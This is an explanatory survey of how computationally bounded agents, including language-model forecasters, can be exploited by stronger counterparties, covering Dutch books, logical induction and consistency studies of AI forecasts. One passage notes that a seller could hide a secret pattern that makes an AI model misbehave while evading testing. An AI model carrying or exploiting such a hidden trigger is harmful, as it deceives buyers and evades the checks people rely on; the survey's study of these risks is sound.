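# Exploitability of bounded AI agents by computationally stronger counterparties

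## What it means to be out-computed and to be exploited

A bounded agent has limited time, memory or random bits, so it cannot work out everything its information implies. People and AI systems are both bounded in this sense. When a bounded agent bets, trades, forecasts or bargains, its counterparty (the other side of the deal) may be able to compute more, and may profit from the difference. Researchers in game theory, cryptography and machine learning have studied how much the stronger side can take and what the weaker side can secure in advance.

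In a simple betting example, someone publishes the product of two large secret primes, and an agent trades tickets that pay 1 if the smaller prime ends in 1 or 3, and nothing otherwise. A large prime can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the four endings are about equally common. The last digit of the published number does not help, since the smaller prime can have any of the four endings whatever that digit is. So the agent offers to buy or sell tickets at 0.50.

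Now suppose a counterparty can factor the number. If the smaller prime ends in 1 or 3, it buys a ticket from the agent for 0.50 and collects 1. If the prime ends in 7 or 9, it sells the agent a worthless ticket for 0.50. It gains 0.50 every time, or 50 on a hundred tickets, and the agent loses the same amount. Both sides have the same information, because the number they have seen determines its factors, but only the counterparty can calculate them.

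The agent could reduce its loss by quoting separate prices for buying and selling. If it buys at 0.40 and sells at 0.60, it loses 0.40 a ticket instead of 0.50. The loss disappears only when it buys at 0 and sells at 1, but then no one has a reason to trade with it because no one can profit.

Declining to bet is sometimes sensible. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Halpern and Pass (2008) describe a player who sees a long random odd number and can guess whether it is prime. The player wins $2 for a right guess, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for declining to guess. A guess has to be right about 99.9 percent of the time to beat the safe dollar, and Halpern and Pass expect most people to take the dollar once the number is long enough. But an agent that always declines is useless as a trader or a forecaster, so a useful guarantee has to limit the agent's losses while still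 letting it act.

### Hard problems

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows as the input gets longer. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Long multiplication runs in polynomial time, and multiplying two 300-digit primes takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications. Recovering the primes from their product by trying one divisor after another could take on the order of 10^300 steps. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP includes P and is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which can be painstaking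 to solve but takes seconds to check. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has published a proof. A problem is computationally hard if no polynomial-time method solves it.

The hardness of a computational problem is usually assumed, not proved. One exception is an algebraic counterpart of "P is not NP", which Anthropic and OpenAI proved in November 2026 and which *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, stresses that the security of public-key encryption rests on a simpler question, separate from P versus NP. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation, as of November 25, that either Anthropic or OpenAI had a polynomial-time factoring method. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026),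 summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that Shor's algorithm factors in polynomial time but needs a quantum computer that nobody has built yet. It also reports that an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to help factor a 270-digit number by coordinating computing capacity, without any new algorithm.

Whether one party out-computes another depends on both machines and on the size of the problem. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) build this into a game in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*. Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. Standard game theory puts no penalty on calculation, so Bob always wins, although in practice one would expect him to lose. In their version, each step of calculation shrinks a player's payoff by a small fraction, which is smaller on a faster computer. If payoffs halve every second, each operation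 reduces the payoff by about a millionth on a machine that does a million operations per second, and by about a trillionth on one that does a trillion.

Bob still always wins if factoring is easy on average. If it is hard on average, Alice gets the large payoff in some equilibria. (The result assumes that the two players' rates are polynomially related, so that neither is vastly larger than the other.) Average hardness also matters for the ticket, because a few very hard numbers would not protect the agent if the typical published number were easy to factor.

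### Four advantages of the stronger party

The factoring counterparty profits because it knows consequences that the agent has not derived. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a starker case, in which an agent chooses between a certain 0.6 and the value of the 10^100-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent can settle any relevant mathematical claim, so it prescribes only computing the digit and choosing accordingly, which does not help an agent that cannot compute it. If the agent cannot predict such digits better than chance, the intuitive choice is the 0.6.

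A stronger party may also be able to predict the agent or run a copy of it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer with two options. The first pays 0.5 for certain, and the second pays 1 only if the agent's own program, run on the same problem, picks the first. An agent that chooses the second option therefore always gets 0. Private randomness is a natural defence against prediction, and *Mirror Games Against an Open Book Player* (2022) shows how much privacy can matter. In a mirror game, two players take turns naming numbers from a fixed range, and a player who repeats a number loses. A player with a small memory and no secrets from her opponent loses with probability close to a half, even if she gets unlimited memory later in the game. The opponent can raise that probability further with a more elaborate strategy.

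Planning is a different skill from prediction. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game over many rounds, and a learning agent adjusts to what it has seen. Each move by the opponent therefore changes the learner's experience and its later responses, as *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes. An opponent that plans far enough ahead can accept worse results now to steer the learner into responses that benefit the opponent more later.

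Finally, a stronger party can hide flaws in what it sells. As with the Sudoku, a flaw may be computationally hard to find but quick to check once someone points it out. A buyer could test an AI model on thousands of inputs and never hit the one pattern, known only to the seller, that makes it misbehave.

### Three measures of exploitation

Exploitability is how much a counterparty can take from an agent beyond a stated baseline. The amount depends heavily on the baseline.

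The simplest baseline is not betting. An agent faces a sure loss when it accepts bets that together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Suppose the agent will pay 0.60 for the ticket on 1 or 3, and also 0.60 for a matching ticket on 7 or 9. Exactly one of the two pays, so an agent that buys both spends 1.20 and collects 1. A losing ticket bought alone at 0.50 is also a sure loss in the eyes of anyone who can factor, because only one ending is mathematically possible, but the agent cannot tell which ticket will lose.

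A small game helps explain a few definitions we need to measure exploitation in games. One player picks a row and the other picks a column. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. Up gives the row player 1 more than Down in either column. If both players choose at the same time, the row player picks Up, the column player's best response is Left, and the row player gets 2.

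A player's security value is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. The column player's security value is 0.5, because tossing a fair coin between Left and Right averages 0.5 against either row, and any other mixture does worse against one of them. An average payoff below the security value is a clear sign of exploitation, since some strategy would have prevented it. But in a large game such as chess, a bounded agent may be unable to compute that strategy.

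The opponent's side of the table supplies another baseline. A player's Stackelberg value is what it earns by committing to its best fixed strategy in public while the other side best-responds. Suppose the row player commits to a fair coin toss between Up and Down. The column player now gets 0.5 from either column, and the definition used by Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, breaks such ties in favour of the player who commits. The column player goes Right and the row player averages 3.5. (Leaning very slightly towards Down makes Right strictly better for the column player, at almost no cost.)

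The Stackelberg value is a good baseline because an opponent needs little computing power to reach it. A computer can find it in polynomial time when the payoffs are written out in a table. Deng and colleagues also proved, under mild assumptions, that an opponent playing one fixed strategy can get arbitrarily close to this value in repeated play against any learner that does about as well in the long run as its best single action. Anything the opponent earns above the Stackelberg value comes from changing its play to exploit the way the agent learns.

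In a zero-sum game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, the two baselines coincide. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that a player's Stackelberg value equals its security value in such games. An opponent that earns more than its own Stackelberg value therefore pushes the agent below the agent's security value. Bets such as the factoring ticket are zero-sum.

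In other games, an opponent can earn more than its Stackelberg value without any loss to the agent. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example in which the learner has a safe action that always pays it 0, and the opponent's Stackelberg value is also 0. By changing its action halfway through, the opponent averages about 1 per round against a common type of learning rule. The learner still averages about 0, which is the most it could have guaranteed itself. Steering can hurt the agent in other settings, though. In a pricing game that Hartline also discusses, a seller can take the full surplus from a buyer using the same type of rule, which is more than a monopolist could earn from the best fixed price.

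### Two shapes of guarantee

Some guarantees hold against every opponent, even one with unlimited computing power, but they compare the agent only with a limited set of alternatives. Suppose that in each round the ticket agent either quotes 0.50 or stays out, and afterwards sees what both choices would have paid. A standard learning rule in Hartline's review keeps the agent's expected total over 10,000 rounds within about 167 of what it would have earned by sticking to the better of the two choices throughout. A counterparty that factors every number can then expect to take at most about 167, instead of 5,000, and the agent will still trade with others if trading is profitable. But the comparison leaves out the option of factoring the number first, so the agent is not guaranteed the profits that a better calculator would have made.

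The set of alternatives can be much larger. Oesterheld and colleagues compare their agent with every strategy that a computer can run within a chosen time limit. Roughly, the agent keeps testing these strategies and follows the ones that earn the rewards they predict. If some option guarantees a payoff in every round, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. If it must repeatedly choose between a sure 0.6 and a bet on a remote digit of π, it will eventually prefer the 0.6, but it may choose badly for some time first.

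Other guarantees offer more but hold only against opponents or tests within a computing limit. Cryptographers routinely rely on such guarantees. Halpern and Pass distinguish perfect security, which holds with probability 1, from statistical security, which allows a negligible chance of error, and from computational security, which covers only adversaries that run in polynomial time. An encrypted auction bid usually has computational security, so rivals within the limit learn nothing useful from it, but one who can break the cipher can read it. Some forecasts have a similar guarantee that no test within the limit can distinguish real events from events drawn at random from the forecaster's own probabilities.

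The weaker party has to guess where the limit lies. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on December 2, 2026 US cybersecurity agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and outside experts said that RSA, the widely used encryption method based on factoring, was unaffected. It was not clear whether the warning referred to research that Anthropic had published days earlier or to something else. Specialists often have to guess too. In *Every call*, a blog post from the week before, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) mentions "endless rumors" that AI labs could break systems in current use, but says he has no specific information on whether they are true.

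## Coherent beliefs and why a bounded agent cannot have them

Coherence means that an agent's probabilities and preferences obey the axioms of probability and expected utility. The best-known defence of coherent probabilities is based on betting. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three axioms:

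- No probability is below 0.
- A logical truth has probability 1.
- If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

De Finetti treated probabilities as prices. An agent that gives a statement probability 0.30 should be willing to buy or sell, for 0.30, a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. According to the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's prices break any of the probability axioms, a bookie can choose a set of trades at those prices that makes the agent lose money whatever happens.

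Suppose an agent gives probability 0.50 to rain tomorrow and 0.60 to no rain. A bookie can sell it a ticket on each outcome for 1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket pays 1, so the agent loses 0.10 whether or not it rains.

| | Gain on rain ticket | Gain on no-rain ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +0.50 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| No rain | −0.50 | +0.40 | −0.10 |

Each ticket looks fair to the agent, but it is guaranteed a loss only if it buys both. If the two probabilities added up to 0.90 instead, the bookie would buy both tickets from the agent for 0.90 and collect 1.

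John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. If an agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. At coherent prices every ticket has an expected profit of zero, so any finite collection does too. A collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected profit.

An incoherent agent may not lose money in practice. It can refuse to bet, or it may never meet a bookie who spots the inconsistency. Philosophers disagree about how much the mere possibility of a sure loss proves.

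### Logical omniscience

The axiom about logical truths is hard for bounded agents to satisfy. Its narrowest version covers only tautologies, which are statements that are true because of how words like "and", "or" and "not" connect their parts. But the converse theorem fails for this version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "if b has F, then something has F", which is not a tautology, although anyone who bets against it is certain to lose. To rule out every such loss, the axiom has to cover all necessary truths, including those of mathematics. A coherent agent must then be logically omniscient, giving probability 1 to every theorem.

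A bookie who has seen the proof of a theorem can exploit any agent that gives the theorem a probability below 1. If the agent's probability is 0.90, the bookie buys a ticket from the agent for 0.90 and collects 1, without needing any extra information about the world. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls it absurd to treat logical and factual knowledge differently in this way. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above one million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

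The factoring ticket has the same problem. Its only coherent price is 1 or 0, depending on the factors, so the agent's price of 0.50 is incoherent. The agent can't notice this by comparing its own prices, because it also charges 0.50 for the matching ticket on 7 or 9, and the two prices add up to 1. Its incoherence here is the same fault as its ignorance of the factors, so only a bookie who can factor the number can exploit it.

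Changing the price does not help. If the agent quotes a price q for both buying and selling, the factoring bookie gains 1 − q when the ticket is a winner and q when it is a loser. Winners and losers are about equally common, so the agent loses about 0.50 on average at every price. If it always quotes 1, its price is coherent about half the time, by luck, but it still loses just as much overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from cases like this that the best betting odds and the most reasonable beliefs can differ. An agent with no idea whether a statement is a theorem seems more reasonable if it is half confident than if it is certain.

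### The cost of checking consistency

Suppose the agent does not have to know any mathematics and only has to keep its probabilities consistent with one another. This is easy in small cases, such as two statements A and B, which allow only four combinations of true and false. Say the agent gives 0.8 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.6 to "if A then B", which is false only when A is true and B is false. The probability that A and B are both true is at most 0.3, so the probability that A is true and B is false is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. "If A then B" can therefore have a probability of at most 0.5, which makes 0.6 incoherent.

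There are 2^n ways to assign true or false to n basic statements, or 1,024 for ten statements and more than a billion for thirty. The agent's probabilities are consistent if some probability distribution over these assignments matches all of the agent's probabilities. Deciding whether such a distribution exists is called probabilistic satisfiability, and *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains that, by de Finetti's theorem, this is equivalent to deciding coherence.

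Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that checking whether an agent's probabilities are coherent is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in NP. The problem stays NP-complete even if each statement the agent prices mentions at most two basic statements. With that restriction, checking ordinary true-or-false statements for consistency takes only polynomial time, so the probabilities add to the difficulty.

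The proof uses a colouring problem, which an exam timetable can illustrate. Suppose an agent bets on which of three time slots each of 50 exams will occupy. It gives each exam a probability of 1/3 for each slot, and it is certain that no exam has two slots and that exams with a student in common never share a slot. These prices are coherent only if a timetable without clashes exists. If there is one, rotating its slots produces two more, and giving each of the three timetables probability 1/3 reproduces all the agent's prices. If there is none, no combination of truth values is consistent with the prices. The agent has priced 150 basic statements, which allow about 10^45 combinations, and deciding whether three slots are enough is an NP-complete problem.

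Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for easier cases, where each priced statement mentions at most two basic ones and the links between the basic statements form no loops.

The bookie also faces a hard problem. A coherent agent can give a fairly short proof of its coherence, because a consistent set of m probabilities always has a supporting distribution that uses at most m + 1 combinations. But a bookie proposing a Dutch book must check that it wins in all 2^n combinations. Searching for the worst combination amounts to solving MAXSAT, which is also NP-complete. An incoherent agent may therefore be safe from bookies who are no better at calculation than it is.

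### Weaker standards

In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested holding an agent only to the logical facts it knows, so that it must assign probability 1 only to sentences it knows to be true (Eells 1990, *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*). In Hacking's sense of knowledge, an agent can know p and know that p implies q without knowing q, because it has never put the two together. Hacking also limits the bookie in the Dutch book argument to knowing no more than the agent about logic or the world. Such a bookie cannot profit from the factoring ticket, and the price of 0.50 is acceptable.

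Eells objects that Hacking's proposal makes an agent rational as long as it is unaware of its own incoherence. By that standard, even the rain prices might count as rational if the agent never compared them. The proposal leaves open how much an agent ought to notice.

Garber still requires coherence, but only within one problem at a time. The agent lists the sentences that matter for the problem and treats each as a single unit, ignoring its internal structure. "This theory implies that observation" can be one of the units. Every way of marking the units true or false counts as a possible state of the world, even if it is mathematically impossible. Since every unit is false in some of these states, the agent can give it any probability without facing a sure loss.

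Garber wanted to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. A logically omniscient scientist would have seen the connection as soon as the theory was proposed, and so could not have become more confident by discovering it later. In one of Garber's numerical examples, an agent is already certain of the observation and gives the theory probability 0.4. It also gives probability 0.4 to the claim that the theory implies the observation, and 0.3 to the theory and the claim both being true. When it learns that the claim is true, its probability for the theory rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

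Garber also proved that an agent can have this kind of uncertainty and still follow a basic rule of inference. The rule requires an agent that is certain of a theory, and certain that the theory implies an observation, to be certain of the observation.

But Garber does not give a general rule for choosing the units, and the choice determines which logical truths the agent must be certain of. The agent must still be certain of every tautology built from the units, however long, and a full truth table for thirty units has more than a billion rows. Yet Eells points out that the agent may doubt something as trivial as "everything that is F is F" if it treats that sentence as a single unit, and he concludes that Garber demands both too much and too little.

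Eells would instead base the standard of rationality on complexity. A rational agent would have to recognise simple logical facts but could miss very complicated ones, or rationality could come in degrees, depending on how complex a fact the agent can handle. This matches the intuition that the rain prices are a mistake and the factoring price is not. But Eells leaves the measure of complexity for others to develop.

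Computational complexity theory does not directly classify individual facts as easy or hard, because it describes how difficulty grows across a whole family of problems. For any single number, a short program can print the factors, and the hard part is finding that program. Logical induction, a more recent approach, limits what computable bettors can win from the agent over time, without classifying individual facts.

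### Incoherence in AI forecasters

Language models often make forecasts that are incoherent in simple ways. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They collected questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, generated more from news articles, and used both to build sets of logically related questions. Most of the forecasters answered 5,000 sets, with each question asked separately.

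Paleka and colleagues scored each set of answers by the profit it would guarantee an arbitrageur, a trader who profits from inconsistent prices. The arbitrageur bets against an imaginary automated market whose prices start at the model's probabilities and shift with each trade, which keeps the profit finite. A set fails if the guaranteed profit reaches 0.01, about what the rain prices of 0.50 and 0.60 would produce.

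They also measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The table gives results for five of the ten checks on the forecasting-site questions. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the correlations cover all the forecasters that scored below 0.25. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

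| Check | Requirement | o1-mini failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 0.57 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 0.51 |
| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as either one, and no likelier than their sum | 48% | 0.14 |
| Conditional | A, times B given A, equals "A and B" | 41% | 0.92 |

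Over all ten checks, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. This is partly because better models are better at both consistency and forecasting. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Individual checks could also mislead, since on the news questions, models that did worse on negation were somewhat more accurate.

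Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o-mini that generated and answered related questions, then adjusted its answers to remove arbitrage between them. The answers became more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. A forecaster can pass the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly without being accurate, by answering 0.5 to every question.

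More recent tests differ on whether to measure the size of a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books in different descriptions of one event, nested series of six events, and events paired with their opposites. It records only whether a Dutch book exists, because a bookie can multiply any sure profit by raising the stakes.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) instead measures the guaranteed profit per dollar staked. It shows that this profit equals the smallest margin of error within which a coherent set of probabilities fits the model's answers. The rain prices score 0.05, since lowering each by 0.05 makes them coherent.

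Andrews and Sarkar gave fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probabilities of all 14 events made up of one, two or three ranges. They asked each question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. At those prices, an arbitrageur could buy bets on the two separate ranges for a total of 0.7833 and sell a bet on the combined range for 0.8167. The payouts cancel, so the arbitrageur keeps the difference whatever the stock does.

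The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could explain at most 0.005 cents. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were very similar (rank correlation 0.91). Some models may have been trained on data from the test period, which could have affected their accuracy scores.

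Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, became less coherent when they added a news headline or an irrelevant note that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent. A note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" was among the most disruptive, and some irrelevant notes raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also produced more incoherence. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95 percent of the answers were identical every time.

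When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model could evidently apply the rules when it saw the events together. Its errors in separate sessions would count against it under Eells's standard, because the logic is simple. They might be excusable under Hacking's standard, because the model couldn't compare its answers within any single session.

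The profits in both studies are hypothetical, because nobody could trade with the models at the probabilities they gave. If a model did trade at such prices, a counterparty would need little computing power to find a Dutch book. Even the longest forecasts in Andrews and Sarkar's main tests, which covered four days, had only 256 possible outcomes to check.

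## Beliefs and choices that bounded bettors cannot exploit without limit

Hacking weakened the Dutch book standard by limiting what the bookie knows, and logical induction weakens it by limiting how much the bookie can compute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that puts prices on mathematical statements and revises them every day. A bettor with limited computing time may win some money from this agent, but it cannot win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. As with Dutch books, gains and losses are measured against not betting. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea behind logical induction to Hacking and Eells.

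### The logical induction criterion

On each day n, the agent publishes a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ of a formal language. A share of φ works like one of de Finetti's tickets, and the agent must buy or sell it at that price.

A program called the deductive process outputs a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Proofs arrive slowly, so the agent has to price most sentences long before it sees a proof or disproof.

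A trader is a computable betting strategy. On day n, it has time polynomial in n to write a formula for its orders, which can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. One simple trader buys whichever of φ and "not not φ" is cheaper and sells the other, in proportion to the price gap.

The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order. Traders want to buy the sentence "my price today is below 0.50" at any price below 0.50, because it is then true, and sell it at 0.50 or above, because it is then false. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance their orders. With continuous formulas, there is always a price at which the orders are zero.

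The last part of the definition is the trader's net worth. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence true or false, respects words like "and" and "not", and makes everything on the list so far true. The trader's net worth in that world is its cash plus what its shares would pay there. A trader exploits the agent if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not bounded above. The agent meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such an agent a logical inductor. (Outcome indistinguishability, a standard for forecasts, has the same shape, with tests in place of traders.)

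Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, and the sentence appears on the list on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day could be down by about 50 by then, in a world where the sentence is false. From then on, every share is certain to pay 1, so the trader gains 0.50 a day. The trader exploits the agent because its losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit. But if the agent raises the price to 1 after 1,000 days and keeps it there, the trader's total profit is 500, a loss to the agent that the criterion permits.

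A trader can also profit from sentences that never appear on the list. If "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ can be proved alone, a trader might buy ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30. The trader pays 5 for shares worth at least 10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the definition uses worlds. A market that paid out only when a proof appeared would price the provability of each sentence, and a sentence and its negation can both be unprovable. Valuing shares in worlds keeps the prices of a sentence and its negation adding up to 1.

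Much of what people expect of a good reasoner follows from this one condition, because a trader could profit from any lasting fault. If a price kept swinging between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices satisfy the probability axioms. The agent is therefore coherent in the limit, though it may be incoherent on any given day.

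A logical inductor learns to price some statements sensibly before they are settled. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, but their proofs take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on to appear. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if the proof is years away. Its price for "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 0.10, provided that no reasoner with the inductor's running time can predict the digits.

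### Building a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. The algorithm simulates all the polynomial-time traders and looks for prices at which their combined orders cannot make money.

For every trader and every whole number b, the algorithm first makes a copy of the trader that can never lose more than a budget of b. Each day it calculates the most the copy's order could lose in any plausible world, and shrinks the order if that is more than what remains of the copy's budget. If the original trader would never have lost as much as b, the copy trades exactly as the original would.

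The next step combines the copies into one fund. The algorithm lists all traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit, and it ignores a program on any day the program exceeds its limit. Trader number k joins on day k, and its copy with budget b trades at 1/2^(k+b) of full size. At these sizes, the fund can never lose more than 2. If any single copy could win without limit, the fund would too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that copy's winnings and loses at most 2 on the others.

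The algorithm then has to set the day's prices, which the fund's orders depend on. It uses an adjustment rule that adds to each price the number of shares the fund would buy at that price, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the fund would buy 6 − 10p shares of some sentence at price p, where a negative number means a sale. At 0.50 the fund would buy one share, so the rule raises the price, and at 0.70 it would sell one, so the rule lowers the price. At 0.60 the fund wouldn't trade, so the price stays the same.

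A fixed point is a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that one exists. At a fixed point the fund buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it cannot gain in any world. The algorithm cannot always find an exact fixed point, so it tries lists of fractions as prices until it finds one at which the fund can gain at most 1/2^n on day n. These gains total at most 1 over all days, so neither the fund nor any trader in it can win without limit.

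These figures also limit how much each trader can win from this algorithm. The fund gains less than 1 and loses at most 2 on the other copies, so trader number k with budget b wins less than 3 × 2^(k+b) from day k onwards. For the twentieth trader with a budget of 10, the limit is about 3.2 billion.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's running time as "abysmal" but do not specify it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. If the fund's orders involve m sentences, the algorithm may have to check each candidate list of prices against 2^m combinations of true and false. They present logical induction as a theoretical ideal that might inspire practical methods.

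A faster program would not remove the problem entirely, because every logical inductor for arithmetic must compute more than the traders it resists. Suppose its prices took only polynomial time to compute. A trader could then calculate today's price of "my price today is below 0.50" before placing its order, buy a share if the price is below 0.50, and sell one otherwise. The order is for a fixed number of shares, so it satisfies the continuity rule. The trader would gain at least 0.50 every time, and if it waited for each bet to settle before making the next, it would never have more than 0.50 at risk.

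### When the protection starts, and against whom

The criterion sets no deadline for the losses to stop. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every theorem, a day after which the inductor's price stays within a chosen distance of 1. Such a program could be used to decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, which no program can do. For any sentence, one could search for a proof and, at the same time, for a price after the computed day that is too low for a theorem. One of the two searches would always succeed, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence eventually stays some distance below 1.

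The protection also covers only traders within the computing limit. Suppose the agent prices one factoring ticket a day, and the published number gets a digit longer each day. If factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm, the criterion does not limit how much a counterparty that factors every number can win.

The same construction works if the criterion is defined for traders with more or less computing time. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that an inductor built for polynomial-time traders also contains one for stronger traders. If we keep only its prices on days 2^(2^n), along with the list of proofs on those days, traders with exponential running time cannot exploit the resulting sequence. The first five of those days are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and roughly 4.3 billion, so the stronger protection develops extremely slowly.

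*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the predictor and the programs it predicts access to the same reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The predictor then belongs to the class of programs it learns about. No ordinary computer can implement such an oracle, so this doesn't directly help a bounded agent.

Logical induction is still a useful model of how a bounded agent could reason about a counterparty. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses agents that can read each other's programs. An agent might cooperate only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate too, but it may have to act before it finds a proof. A logical inductor could assign a probability to the opponent cooperating in the meantime, and revise it as more proofs become available.

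### Choosing which proofs to reveal

So far the proofs have come from a neutral source, but a counterparty that knows more mathematics than the agent could choose which ones to show it. Abram Demski studies this case for a Bayesian agent in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. When the agent sees a proof, it drops the possibilities that the proof rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

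Suppose the agent gives an undecided sentence x a probability of 50 percent. The counterparty finds a theorem t that the agent considers only 50 percent likely if x is true. It does not reveal t but proves the weaker statement "if x then t", which is a theorem because t is one.

| Possibility | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| x and t | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| x and not t | 0.25 | 0 |
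| not x | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The agent's probability for x falls from 0.50 to 0.33, which halves the odds on x. After ten such proofs, the odds are 1 to 1,024. Theorems of the form "if not x then t" have the opposite effect, and twenty of them would then take the odds to 1,024 to 1. The counterparty never lies, and the agent applies Bayes' rule correctly.

If the agent trades at its own probabilities, the counterparty can buy shares of x at about 0.001, show the agent twenty more theorems, and sell the shares back at about 0.999. It gains almost 1 per share whether or not x is true, and can then start again.

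The counterparty can always find a suitable t. If, given x, the agent thought every theorem more than 50 percent likely, it would think every refutable sentence less than 50 percent likely. A program could then separate theorems from refutable sentences by checking these probabilities, and logicians have proved that no program can do this for arithmetic. The argument assumes that the agent's probabilities are computable, that they follow the usual rules for "and" and "not", and that no theorem has probability 0.

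Demski credits this version of the proof mainly to Garrabrant, and extends it to an agent that updates on the fact that t is provable instead of on t itself. Unlike the simpler version in the table, the extension relies on a model of bounded rationality that Demski later called "highly questionable" in *Questioning GLS-coherence*.

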